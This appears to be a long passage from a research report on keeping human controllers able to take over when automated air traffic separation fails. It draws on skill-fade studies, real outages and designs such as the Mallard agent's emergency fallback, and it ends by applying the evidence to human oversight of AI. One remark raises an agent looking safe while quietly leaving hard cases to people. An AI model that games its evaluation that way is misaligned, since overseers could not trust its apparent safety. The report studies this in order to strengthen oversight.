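In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), sixteen working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, flew a simulator with varying amounts of automation. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and its on-screen steering guidance switched off, yet the group's hand flying was mostly intact. During arrivals flown without either aid, the pilots left the assigned course once in 48 opportunities.

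The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer. Only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from the runway without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum height for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. They made these errors because they lost track of where they were and what came next, although most had no trouble operating the older navigation equipment.

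The researchers also gave the pilots faulty instruments and secretly disabled the warnings for these faults. The pilots were much better at noticing that something was wrong than at dealing with it. All 16 remarked on a slow altimeter, but 12 still strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 flew on until the stall warning went off.

Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they could not show that anyone's skills had declined. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the flight also made more navigation errors, and some of the apparent skill loss may have been a habit of not following what the automation was doing. A 1971 experiment they cite provides better evidence of loss. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well,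 but their memory for procedures and ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly.

Controllers do not steer aircraft, so their work consists almost entirely of the kind of skill that pilots lost. They cannot rely on long experience to protect it. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an approach by hand in a simulator. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reports that recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience did. The comparison is observational, and pilots who fly well by hand may choose to do it more often.

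### Endoscopists who worked with AI

The most widely discussed recent evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations, then used it on some days and not others. The paper compares how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in roughly the three months before and after the centres introduced the software.

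| Examinations | Number | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by six percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), although the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

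A before-and-after comparison can show that detection fell, but not that the AI caused the fall. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the decline remained. They could not adjust for how long doctors spent looking, because they had no data on it. Poland had also suspended its screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, or the extra patients may have had fewer adenomas.

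The last row of the table gives some reason to suspect such a cause. Trials have generally found that this kind of software raises detection, yet doctors using it here found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier. Deskilling could explain this if it outweighed the software's help, but so could a change in patients or workload that affected both kinds of day. A comparison with similar centres that didn't use AI would have helped to separate these explanations. If detection at those centres had fallen by four points over the same months, only two points of the six-point fall could reasonably be attributed to the AI.

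Lack of practice is an unlikely explanation in any case, because the doctors still did 648 unaided examinations in the second period, or about 34 each. If the AI was responsible, it probably changed how they looked rather than what they could see. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that reliance on the software may have made doctors less motivated and less focused when working without it. For a human fallback, this would be a separate problem from disuse, and practice alone might not fix it.

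A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no decline in unaided detection. It followed a Japanese centre that had the software in half its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. Across 4,712 matched patients, unaided detection held up over time, and it improved among doctors who had been good at it from the start. This study was also observational, and it covered only one centre. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a commentary on both studies, points out that doctors at the Japanese centre found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without AI. This is possibly because the software drew attention to trivial growths, which would be a drawback of using the AI rather than a loss of skill.

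The medical evidence is therefore a reason to measure unaided performance after automation is introduced, but not a reliable estimate of how far that performance will fall.

### People who never worked manually

The pilots and doctors in these studies learned their work before they came to rely on automation, or at least learned to do it unaided. Casner and colleagues warned that their reassuring result for hand flying depends on such training and might not hold if airlines reduced it. Controllers trained after separation is automated may never learn to separate aircraft themselves.

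A before-and-after study would miss this problem, because someone who never had a skill cannot show a decline in it. Researchers would have to compare new controllers with those trained earlier, and they could do so only while both groups were still working. If a centre replaced 4 percent of its controllers a year, starting with the longest-serving, 40 percent of the staff would never have separated live traffic manually after ten years. After 25 years, no one at the centre, including the instructors, would have done so.

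During the pandemic, EASA reported that trainees working live traffic under supervision could not reach the required standard because there was too little traffic, and that instructors' teaching skills were at risk. *Safely Navigating the Industry Restart*, by the international controllers' federation IFATCA, also warned that skills usually acquired during this training could suffer. An automated sector would have plenty of traffic, but software would do the work that trainees need to practise.

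Direct evidence about learning with AI is still limited and comes from outside air traffic control. Gan and Gan cite a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which AI assistance affected how well people learned a programming library, and the effect depended on how they used the AI. So trainees can still learn with AI assistance, but they may have to use it in particular ways.

Europe has some time to decide how to train its controllers. In its *Automation roadmap*, SESAR JU, the European partnership for air traffic research, foresees tools that support early detection and resolution of conflicts by 2035. An industry contributor quoted by CANSO expects many routine tasks to become unnecessary and controllers to need more flexibility and resilience. But controllers now develop the judgement they use in unusual situations through routine work, so they would have to be trained in that judgement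 another way.

### Refresher training and scheduled manual work

Some professions already require recent practice. Gan and Gan describe the US rules for nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence. Those who fall short need 40 hours of supervised work before they can return. Operators also take an annual operating test and practise specified abnormal events. US airline pilots need three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days.

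These rules guarantee recent experience, but not necessarily practice without automation. An operator can complete a shift while the plant runs mostly automatically. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, but three years later government auditors found that the agency was not in a good position to determine how often they did. Practice for US controllers is even less consistent. AVweb's *COVID-19 Lessons* describes training every six months that mostly reviews the rules, and says controllers rarely use simulators just to practise.

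How much practice a fallback controller would need is unknown, and the cost depends heavily on the amount. Seven eight-hour shifts a quarter would take 224 hours a year, or 14 percent of working time for a controller who works 1,600 hours, so the centre would need considerably more staff. A two-hour simulator session each month would take only 1.5 percent. There is no evidence that either amount would preserve a controller's ability to take over.

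Having controllers practise manually on live traffic would require fewer simulators but could reduce capacity. NASA's most automated trial allowed twice as many aircraft in a sector as its trial condition close to current operations. Before letting controllers separate such traffic by hand, a centre would have to cut it roughly in half or wait for a quiet period. The controllers would then not be practising with the heavy traffic they might have to take over. They could safely practise with that much traffic only in a simulator, and even this will not help if the sector holds more aircraft than anyone can separate manually.

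Simulators can teach skills. Gan and Gan cite medical research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training did. Controllers in the 2022 survey also rated simulator sessions among the best remedies for skill fade, although this was only their opinion. But Casner and colleagues found that pilots who said their regular training included puzzling instrument readings handled the faulty instruments no better than the others. With only 16 pilots, the researchers could have missed a modest benefit, but they suspected that the training covered only a few familiar failures.

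An organisation may also have less reason to pay for practice as its automation improves. Gan and Gan model an organisation that uses people and an automated checker to find errors, and weighs the cost of practice against the errors it prevents when deciding how much to fund. In their example, a better checker raises detection from 86.8 to 99.3 percent while it is working, and the organisation then stops funding routine practice. When the better checker first fails, staff find only 21.5 percent of errors, compared with 75 percent when the weaker one first fails. These figures follow from the model's assumptions, not from observations of real organisations, but the incentive is plausible because practice costs money every month and may prevent almost no errors until the automation fails.

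Training controllers after a failure is too late for the traffic already in the sector, and it may also be too slow if a centre has to withdraw faulty software for months. Suppose controllers lose a tenth of their skill each month and new training takes four months to have any effect. To stay at the required level until then, they must start at about 1.37 times that level (1 ÷ 0.9³). The centre would therefore have to train them well beyond the minimum while the software was still working.

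The National Research Council recommended recurrent training in any manual skills that recovery requires, and designing systems so that recovery does not depend on skills likely to degrade.

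## What controllers do when real systems fail

Radar, radio and flight-data systems sometimes fail in service. The controllers who then have to cope separate traffic every working day, and they have usually kept aircraft apart even without equipment that seems indispensable. This is the best evidence for human fallback, but its value depends on what the controllers still had to work with in each case and how soon somebody reduced the traffic.

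### Radar without radio, and radio without radar

At about 4:30 one afternoon in September 2004, the radio system shut down at the Los Angeles Air Route Traffic Control Center, which handles cruising traffic over Southern California and most of Arizona and Nevada. The system turned itself off because technicians had missed a maintenance check required every 30 days. The backup then failed too because it was misconfigured, according to the FAA's explanation in the New York Sun's *Computer Glitch Leads to Havoc in the Skies*.

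The Los Angeles Times' *Human Errors Silenced Airports* reported that the radar kept working, although some officials had first said that it failed as well. Controllers could see the aircraft but could not talk to them. They telephoned other facilities to ask them to take over the flights, and pilots switched to those facilities' frequencies. Ghaffari, who led the controllers' union at the centre, called such a situation "chaotic" in the Los Angeles Times' *System Failure Snarls Air Traffic in the Southland*, and said the radio system had been very reliable until that day.

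The outage lasted more than three hours. About 800 flights were late, diverted or cancelled, and aircraft came too close at least five times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA to Probe Radio Failure*. An FAA spokesman called the union's claims "wildly overstated" in AVweb's *Humans (Not Equipment) Blamed For Radio Failure*, and the two sides disagreed about the distances in two of the cases. The Sun Journal reported that three workers filed injury claims, saying they were traumatised by watching flights veer towards one another while unable to act. The controllers found a way to transfer the aircraft to people who could contact them, but until each transfer was complete, the aircraft depended on earlier instructions, their pilots and TCAS.

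The same centre lost power on 18 July 2006, with roughly 200 aircraft in its airspace. The radios came back 15 minutes after the backup generators went down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fail-Safe Fails*, but the radar screens stayed dark much longer. The outage lasted two hours. The FAA said no aircraft had lost separation, but the NTSB was still checking this when the Los Angeles Times published *Outage at FAA Facility Investigated*.

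After the first outage, a Seattle controller explained why radio matters more than radar. Cox (2004) wrote in *more on LA ATC Failure* that controllers without radar can ask pilots for their positions and keep aircraft apart by height and spacing, but controllers without radio can do almost nothing. The two Los Angeles outages fit this explanation, though two cases cannot establish it. In 2006 the controllers also had neither radar nor radio for the first 15 minutes. If the FAA was right that nothing went wrong in that time, the most likely reason is that the controllers had already put the aircraft on safe paths.

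Procedural control, in which controllers separate aircraft using position reports, commonly requires ten minutes between two aircraft at the same height on the same route. At 480 knots that is 80 nautical miles, compared with five under radar, so a route that was full under radar control could carry only a sixteenth as many aircraft at each height.

### The American ground stop of November 2026

On 13 November 2026, a contractor's technician was making a second attempt to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, after the first had failed. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress that the technician forced the installation through (Mitchell, 2026, *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic*, Atlanta Journal-Constitution). The network became unstable, and a flood of messages overloaded old copper lines. Transportation Secretary Duffy said there were over 1,000 connection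 attempts every four to five seconds (Associated Press, 2026, *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights thousands of miles*). Radar and radio began to fail intermittently.

The trouble affected as many as 17 of the 22 regional centres. In Bohrer and D'Innocenzio's article *Inside the FAA's Communication Breakdown*, the former FAA manager Michael McCormick called it a "rolling outage", in which one centre recovers and another is hit. It was harder to handle in one respect than the Los Angeles radio failure, because controllers could not count on a neighbouring centre to take over an aircraft.

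The instability began shortly after 3:30 p.m., and at 3:54 the FAA stopped all departures nationwide, according to ABC News' *Nationwide ground stop lifted after more than 4 hours* (2026). The 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely with the help of what Duffy called "well-known procedures". The FAA lifted the stop at 8:15 p.m. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said that evening that the public had never been in danger. But Mitchell reported that the FAA knew only that the system was overloaded and that lives would be at risk if it failed. Mullin's assurance did not include a count of losses of separation, so the outage is better evidence that controllers landed every aircraft than that they kept full separation throughout.

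The decision to stop traffic was quick by the standards of such events. Bedford said Duffy had told the team to do what it needed to unless it was completely sure flying was safe. AVweb's *Nightmare at Oakland Center* reports that during an earlier blackout of about an hour at the California center, staff expected their radios and radar to return "any moment now". People who expect the equipment back within a minute have little reason to divert flights, and more aircraft may arrive while they wait.

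### What manual processing did to capacity in Britain

A failure can force a large cut in traffic even when controllers can still see and speak to every aircraft. On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the British provider NATS lost its automatic processing of flight plans when its Flight Plan Reception Suite Automated system failed (NATS, 2023). A flight plan gives an aircraft's route, height and speed, and control centres use it to label aircraft on radar and tell each sector which aircraft to expect.

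Aviation News Online reported that the software could not process the plan for one flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly, and that the systems went into maintenance mode. A second copy of the same software does not protect against a plan that the software cannot handle.

The software had handled more than 15 million plans since September 2018, according to The Stack. That is about 8,300 a day, or 350 an hour averaged over day and night, including the pandemic, when there was much less traffic. If a person takes two minutes to enter a plan by hand, two people could enter 60 an hour, about a sixth of the average. Keeping up would take about twelve people working without a break, and more on a busy summer day. A centre that depends on automatic processing has no reason to keep that many trained people on standby.

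The failure affected an estimated 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, 95,000 were delayed by more than three hours, and 300,000 had shorter delays. Airport Technology reported more than 1,500 cancelled flights. NATS later added filters to block flight plans with the same problem, and an instruction for restarting the system quickly. These measures reduce how often, or for how long, manual processing is needed, but they don't make it faster.

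The UK fallback was safe, but manual processing could support only a fraction of normal traffic, so the remaining flights had to wait or stay on the ground. The FAA also limited traffic in January 2023, when it stopped departures nationwide because the system that gives pilots safety notices before a flight had failed. Neither failed system was responsible for separating aircraft. If software were doing that in sectors with twice the traffic a person can handle, returning to manual control would mean removing at least half the aircraft, some of them already in the air.

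### Ordinary failures and how centres prepare for them

Most failures are much smaller than these. Shorrock and Straeter interviewed staff at four European centres, including controllers, supervisors and engineers. At one centre, a computer fault had removed the whole radar service for 100 seconds early in the morning. In that time, two jets flying head-on at 480 knots each would close by nearly 27 nautical miles. An outage that long might hardly matter with few aircraft about, but in a full sector it could use up most of the time available to resolve a conflict. Several controllers stressed that many of the failures they had seen were much worse in heavy or complex traffic.

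Some faults were less obvious. Aircraft identification codes sometimes switched, so an aircraft appeared in the wrong position on the display. Controllers routinely look out for such anomalies. A controller who has just spoken to a pilot near one boundary of the sector has a good chance of noticing if the aircraft's label appears at the other. Someone who has only been watching software has fewer expectations about where each aircraft should be, and so is less likely to notice the error.

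One centre had also discovered that error messages could congest a local network and disable forty adjacent workstations, even if no component had completely failed. Engineers would have received only one warning, which they might have missed among many others. The centre dealt with the problem before it caused an outage. In 2026, a flood of messages congested the American network in much the same way.

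Only two of the centres had procedures to help controllers deal with a failure of the air traffic system. One had written "fallback briefs" for every fault scenario it had identified, with different versions for controllers and supervisors, and staff had used some of them successfully. The other kept checklists for the backup system at every workstation. Even where procedures existed, controllers might not know them well or might not have had refresher training. Some staff said people handled infrequent problems ad hoc until somebody devised a procedure.

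Training also varied between centres. Staff at two centres said that new controllers practised working without radar in their initial training and again every year. At another, controllers used the backup telephones twice a month but had no training in system failures. In two of the four centres, only the older controllers had learned procedural control. Some staff worried that more reliable equipment gave controllers fewer chances to learn how to recover from failures, as Bainbridge had predicted.

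Interviewees at one centre said it had just enough people to cover every position. A major failure would therefore leave it short of staff, and it could not easily release anyone for simulator training. Controllers seem to have handled real failures partly through ordinary skill and improvisation, so their successes do not show that centres are generally well prepared.

### How cutting traffic helps, and how quickly

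In the large outages, somebody reduced the traffic. Reducing traffic takes time, but it makes recovery easier because the controller has fewer aircraft to follow and more room to move them.

Suppose 15 aircraft are spread evenly through a sector, and each takes 15 minutes to cross it. If no more enter, one leaves every minute, so ten remain after five minutes and none after 15. With 30 aircraft in the same sector, two leave every minute. The controller would still have about 23 aircraft when the head-on pair in the earlier example breached the separation minimum after 221 seconds. The number would fall to 15 after seven and a half minutes.

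Stopping departures works more slowly, because aircraft that have already taken off keep arriving. In November 2026, about 20 minutes passed between the first instability and the ground stop, and thousands of aircraft still had to land. Cutting traffic therefore makes the later part of an outage safer but does little for conflicts only minutes away. In those first minutes, controllers have to handle the aircraft they already have. In the real outages, they had already been handling that much traffic themselves, whereas NASA's high-density simulations involved more than they could have handled without the software.

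Aircraft that a controller refuses also have to go somewhere. In 2004, other facilities could take over flights from Los Angeles because their own radios worked. That help is much less dependable when most of the country's centres have the same trouble. Automated separation assurance could fail this way if every centre used the same software, because one flaw might stop it everywhere at once. Neighbouring controllers would then be taking over their own sectors from the automation and could hardly accept more aircraft.

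### What the outages prove

The record is evidence against a very pessimistic view of human fallback. The Los Angeles radios had been reliable, and they failed suddenly together with their backup, yet controllers quickly found another way to get instructions to pilots. Trained people are evidently not always helpless when a failure is rare and unexpected. The telephone calls also support one of the main reasons for keeping a person: people can improvise when designers have not foreseen the problem.

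But all these controllers were separating traffic themselves when their tools failed, not supervising software that did it for them. They had a current picture of the traffic and daily practice at separating it, and a dead radio or a blank screen is hard to miss. The traffic was also no denser than people could manage with working equipment. A human fallback for separation software might have none of these advantages, particularly if the software fails silently.

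The outages therefore support relying on people when the software only advises or plans, as the FAA's SMART tool does. When a controller has to take over separation, the outages mainly show what the controller can do after noticing the failure and understanding the traffic. The simulator studies are better evidence of whether the controller would do those two things.

Nobody can calculate a success rate from these cases, even for the loss of tools, because failures with a quick recovery rarely attract attention. AVweb's *Screens (Briefly) Go Blank At California TRACON* reported that when screens went blank at Southern California's approach control centre, the backup worked, the controllers kept radio contact and the screens were back within five minutes. That failure made the news only because dozens of flights were late. The 100-second radar loss in Europe became public through an interview.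 Famous outages are disproportionately those in which the backup failed too, so they make equipment failures look more dangerous than they usually are.

Under-reporting can also hide harm. AVweb expected that most losses of separation during the Oakland blackout would never be reported. The staff who would file the reports are busy at the time, and if the radar is down there may be no recording to check. Agencies have a reason to play down what happened and unions to stress it, as the dispute over the 2004 distances suggests. Controllers also do not always cope. Before the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, the controller was working with some of his equipment out of service for maintenance.

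Providers could make the record more useful by logging every loss of radar, radio or flight data, however short, along with the number of aircraft in each affected sector and the smallest distance between any two of them. If a provider's own radar failed, recordings from neighbouring centres or the aircraft could fill some of the gaps.

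## Designs that ask less of the human fallback

The controllers in the Los Angeles outages had been separating the traffic themselves and had no more of it than they could manage. Designers of automated separation can try to give a human fallback the same advantages. They can also have other software make the traffic safe in the first minutes after a failure, so the controller has less to do in a hurry.

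### Keeping the decision with the controller

If controllers keep making the decisions themselves, they don't have to take over decision-making from the automation. The National Research Council recommended this design for tasks with a lot of uncertainty and risk. It supported extensive automation for gathering and presenting information but was more cautious about software that chooses what to do.

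The council used a ten-step scale for such choices. At step four, the computer suggests one option. At step six, it acts unless a person vetoes the action in time. At step seven, it acts and then informs the person, and human fallback begins roughly there. For uncertain and risky tasks, the council wanted automation only to suggest an option. Software could hand an aircraft to the next sector by itself, because the result is predictable. The result of an instruction to turn or climb is less certain, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may get it wrong.

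The council also advised that controllers carry out a suggested action by hand or by voice, because this would encourage them to review it first. It did not rule out more automation, but a more automated system would have to keep controllers from losing vigilance, awareness and skill, and allow for recovery from failure. The simulator studies have not shown that any system does this in dense traffic.

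The main objection is that the controller becomes a bottleneck. In NASA's three-hour runs, controllers and software together sent about 1.45 instructions a minute in each sector. If software had proposed all of them, and the controller had taken 18 seconds to judge each one and 10 to give it by radio, this would have filled 41 seconds of every minute, leaving 19 for scanning the traffic, handovers and pilots' requests. Approving each proposal with a keystroke would cut the time to about 26 seconds a minute, but would remove the prompt to review that the council wanted.

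NASA's 2012 comparison is also evidence against limiting software to suggestions. Losses of separation were far more common when software only suggested solutions than when it could send them to aircraft itself, although controllers had more practice by that later stage.

Trapsilawati, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Integration of conflict resolution automation and vertical situation display*, found that an aid that advised controllers on resolving conflicts improved performance by 13.7 percent and lowered workload by 46.4 percent compared with manual work. An advisory design therefore probably gives up only part of the capacity that full automation promises. Its remaining weakness is that controllers may stop examining proposals that are nearly always right. Even then, they would still give every instruction themselves and have some idea of what each aircraft was doing.

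### Handing work back from time to time

If software does have to act by itself, it could return the task to a person now and then. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this in a flight simulation with three 30-minute sessions. Participants did a tracking task, managed fuel, and watched for failures in the software that monitored the engines.

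Everyone detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. One group then monitored the engines manually for ten minutes. In a second group, only people whose detection had fallen below a set standard did so, and the control group had no manual period. After the software resumed the task, both groups with a manual period detected significantly more of its failures. The National Research Council put the improvement at about 66 percent and said it lasted about 20 minutes.

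This is a large benefit for ten minutes' work, but people could still miss many failures. If they had been catching 30 percent, a 66 percent improvement would raise that to about 50 percent. If the benefit disappears after 20 minutes, maintaining it would take ten minutes of manual work in every half hour. That may be practical for engine gauges, but not for a sector with more aircraft than anyone can separate manually.

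Hilburn's 1996 studies, which the council describes, came closer to the real job. Experienced controllers worked simulated traffic in a sector south of Amsterdam, with software that could detect conflicts and suggest solutions. In one study, the simulation switched between manual control and software advice as traffic rose and fell. Controllers had a lower workload than under constant manual control or constant software advice, particularly in heavy traffic. They also reacted faster to occasional faults in the data link, but this was only a trend.

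Matching automation to workload has a drawback for a fallback, however, because controllers then get their manual practice only in light traffic.

Who decides when to switch also matters. The council cites evidence that very frequent switching can harm performance, especially when the operator has no say in it. In another flight simulation, some participants turned the automation on and off as they liked, while the computer imposed the same pattern of switches on others. Those who chose performed better overall, so the benefit did not come just from the amount or timing of the automation. The council therefore suggested letting users adjust highly automated systems to their needs. But controllers who can choose may leave reliable software on all the time and get no practice doing the work themselves.

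Researchers later tried to predict when a controller would need help. *Adaptive Automation Based on Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making* describes a system that judges the quality of a controller's decisions and offers support before workload rises. The system improved safety and efficiency compared with manual control. *Evaluation of a Decision Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* reports that more support of this kind frustrated participants and made them less willing to accept it, without improving their workload ratings. The researchers concluded that decision support is problematic unless software can better infer what a controller intends. That difficulty would be greater in a handback, when the controller also has to understand the software's plan.

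### Sharing the traffic aircraft by aircraft

Another approach assigns some flights to software and the rest to the controller. In *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2022), de Rooij, Tisza and colleagues describe such a plan for EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre, which controls high-altitude traffic over the Low Countries and part of Germany. Software would take "basic" flights, which need little monitoring or thought. The controller would remain responsible for every aircraft and could take back any flight from the software.

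Dividing a sector's flights between software and a controller would give the controller continuous practice with live traffic, which the questions in the Delft engagement experiment could not do. It would also leave fewer aircraft to take over if the software stopped. If the software were handling ten of a sector's 20 flights, the controller would have to take over ten aircraft instead of 20.

The difficulty lies in conflicts between an aircraft directed by the controller and one directed by the software. If each directs ten of 20 aircraft, 100 of the 190 possible pairs are mixed. Basic flights would probably cause fewer conflicts than the others, but mixed conflicts could still be common. The software could steer its own aircraft around the controller's, which reduces the controller's work but can produce inefficient routes. It could also propose a solution or leave the conflict to the controller.

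In an earlier simulation by the same researchers, six controllers could hand flights to software and take them back. They found this acceptable, but seemed to pay so little attention to the delegated flights that these dropped out of their mental picture. The controller would therefore be out of the loop for half the sector and have to recover that half after a failure. That is still better than being out of the loop for all of it, provided one person can handle the total traffic.

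### Showing the controller more

Better displays could help a controller keep track of the traffic, or catch up faster after losing track of it. A radar display shows aircraft from above, with their heights as numbers. According to the National Research Council, controllers cope well with the numbers but find it hard to visualise climbs and descents. Most losses of separation in NASA's three-hour runs involved climbing or descending aircraft. A vertical situation display addresses this weakness by showing heights as positions on a side view.

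Trapsilawati and colleagues found that adding such a display to their conflict-resolution aid improved controllers' situation awareness and reduced their workload. When the aid failed for the first time, the awareness that the display supported offset 30 percent of the resulting loss in performance, though most of the loss remained. This result is valuable because the first failure is the one most like a rare failure in service.

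The National Research Council considered displays that clearly show what the automation is doing necessary but "not sufficient" for a rapid response to failure, because people seem to remember the state of a system better when they make choices about it themselves. It cited a 1997 study by Isaac in which software updated the flight strips, the records that controllers keep for each aircraft. Controllers who no longer updated the strips themselves had poorer awareness when the radar failed.

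### Automatic protection that acts first

A controller has more time to recover if another system prevents collisions in the meantime. TCAS already does this, and a fault in automated separation assurance is unlikely to disable it. TCAS is therefore almost as independent as a backup needs to be, although an aircraft that transmits the wrong altitude can cause errors in both systems.

TCAS prevents collisions but not losses of separation. Its instructions can also conflict with a controller's, and *Graceful Degradation of Air Traffic Operations* (Gariel and Feron, 2008) notes that this happened in the 2002 collision over Germany. The National Research Council reported that controllers were sometimes unaware of manoeuvres TCAS had ordered. A controller who has just taken over is especially likely to give a late instruction that contradicts TCAS, so the rule that pilots follow TCAS matters even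 more with a human fallback.

NASA's design put a separate short-range function between the main software and TCAS. This function, which sent the emergency turns in NASA's trials, in principle gives the aircraft more room than TCAS does and spares the controller the most urgent decisions. But in about half of the losses of separation in the three-hour runs, its turn caused the loss or failed to prevent it. Acting earlier gives a backup more ways to resolve a conflict, though it also increases the opportunity to create a new one. If the backup relies on the same radar tracks as the main software, an error in the tracks can cause both to fail.

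Mallard, a research agent for separating en-route traffic, has its own emergency action. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent, which is built from rules based on controllers' expertise. When Mallard predicts a conflict, it tries standard remedies in order of preference, such as moving both aircraft to parallel lanes or sending one lower. It simulates the whole sector after each remedy and tries to resolve any new conflict. If three remedies in a row fail to produce a safe plan for every aircraft, it goes back and tries a different combination.

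If every combination fails, Mallard finds an unoccupied height for each of the two aircraft, sends them there immediately and alerts the controllers. Kent and colleagues count any use of this fallback in their tests as a failure. They are right to do so, because an agent could otherwise look safe while regularly leaving the hardest cases to people.

A simple change of height is easy for a controller to understand and gives them time to think. But Mallard chooses the heights using the same data as before, so the fallback isn't independent. The fallback also starts only when Mallard has detected a conflict it cannot solve, so it doesn't protect against conflicts that Mallard never predicted. Dense traffic leaves fewer empty heights, and those may be far away. At 1,500 feet a minute, an aircraft needs two minutes and 40 seconds to descend 4,000 feet, and it may have to pass through heights that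 others are using.

The controller who receives the alert may know little about Mallard's reasoning. Kent and colleagues propose a sparse display for live work, showing planned paths, upcoming instructions and conflict alerts, because the full reasoning would be a distraction. Control would also return to people, or to other tools, when severe weather forced many aircraft off their planned routes, so controllers would take over when traffic was least orderly. Mallard has so far had only early tests on a few simple training scenarios, so its fallback is worth testing further but is not yet evidence of safety.

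### Limiting the traffic

A centre could also limit each sector to the number of aircraft a controller could separate if the automation stopped. The thresholds in NASA's 2012 comparison ranged from 18 to 36 aircraft, which would allow 72 to 144 flights an hour if each aircraft took 15 minutes to cross the sector. Keeping the lower limit would give up the entire increase in capacity that automated separation was meant to provide. The software could still reduce workload and find more efficient paths, but this might not be enough to justify its cost.

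Even 18 may be too many, because that threshold suits a controller who is already working the traffic. Someone taking over after an hour of monitoring can probably handle fewer. Nobody has established how many fewer, so a centre would need to run realistic takeover trials at different traffic levels before adopting this design.

Planning software such as the FAA's SMART could still raise capacity within the limit by spreading out bunches of traffic.

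### Arranging traffic so that it stays safe

Dense traffic is less dangerous after a failure if the aircraft are already on paths that keep them apart. Gariel and Feron call this graceful degradation, meaning that operations stay safe as equipment fails. Their example is a departing aircraft that receives a complete, collision-free path before take-off and can follow it even if its radio fails.

They also simulated eight aircraft flying towards a common point near an airport at 200 knots, spaced 3.5 nautical miles apart. Satellite positioning then failed, and as the aircraft's positions became less certain, the required distance between them grew from 3 to 5 nautical miles over about three and a half minutes. Aircraft following one another on the same path would be too close after about 52 seconds.

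A computer calculated one turn for each of eight aircraft to keep them all apart, in 1,650 different arrangements. In the worst case, the turns averaged 10.6 degrees when the aircraft arrived in a narrow stream and 14.2 degrees when they came from a wide range of directions, a difference Gariel and Feron did not consider significant. This suggests that looser arrival patterns need not make a failure much harder to handle, at least for a computer that works out all the turns together. A controller who took ten seconds to radio each aircraft would need 80 seconds for the calls alone.

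Fixed routes can remove some of this work. Mallard's airspace has lanes 3.5 miles to either side of each route's centre line, so opposite lanes are seven miles apart. If every aircraft stays within one mile of its lane, two aircraft in opposite lanes are always at least five miles apart, even if nobody is watching them. Fixed routes are less flexible, though, and de Rooij and colleagues point out that airlines prefer direct routes because they are more efficient. Direct routes also make it harder for controllers to rely on their knowledge of where conflicts usually occur, so fixed ones would help a controller who had to take over.

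Kent and colleagues designed Mallard to reject any plan that would lead to a loss of separation within 15 minutes if every aircraft in the sector lost radio contact. If Mallard itself stopped, the same rule would give the controller up to 15 minutes to take over, instead of the few minutes in the earlier head-on example, because the instructions the aircraft already had would keep them apart.

This may be the most promising idea for dense traffic, because it builds the available time into the design instead of relying on the controller to be quick. A conflict could still occur within the 15 minutes if the plan was based on wrong data or if aircraft did not fly as the simulation predicted. The rule also excludes plans that depend on a later instruction, which probably reduces capacity somewhat.

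### What each design leaves to the controller

The designs differ in what would happen if the controller did nothing for the first few minutes after a failure. Advisory software, periodic manual work, shared traffic and better displays strengthen the human layer by giving the controller more practice or a better picture of the traffic, but they would not keep the aircraft apart by themselves. Limiting the traffic also strengthens the human layer, because it leaves the controller with a manageable workload. Justifying any of these designs requires evidence about how people perform, preferably from controllers who face a failure they did not expect.

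TCAS, NASA's short-range function and Mallard's emergency change of height replace the controller in the most urgent part of the recovery, as do lanes and plans that keep aircraft apart without further instructions. The safety they provide depends on software, data and the layout of the airspace, and a safety case should count it separately from the controller's contribution. If a sector would stay safe after a software failure only because of TCAS, its controller is not a working fallback.

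If automatic protection handles the first minutes after a failure, controllers can be more useful later. They would have time to stop new arrivals, find out what had failed and deal with aircraft the designers had not planned for, much as controllers did in the real outages. But they would get even less practice at urgent conflicts, so designers should not count on them to resolve one if the automatic protection also fails.

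## How far the air traffic evidence applies to other AI systems

We can infer that less prepared overseers of AI will do worse than controllers only if their job is at least as hard. A doctor checking an AI's reading of a scan may know little about how the software fails, but can set the scan aside and look again later, which a controller can't do because the aircraft keep moving.

### What controllers have that others lack

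Air traffic providers select their controllers, train and license them, and limit how long they work at a console without a break. The separation minimum is a numerical standard for failure, so a radar recording can usually show whether two aircraft came too close. The conflict alert and TCAS monitor for the same danger as the controller. If the workload gets too high, controllers can refuse aircraft and managers can hold departures. Staff report incidents, so providers can learn from them.

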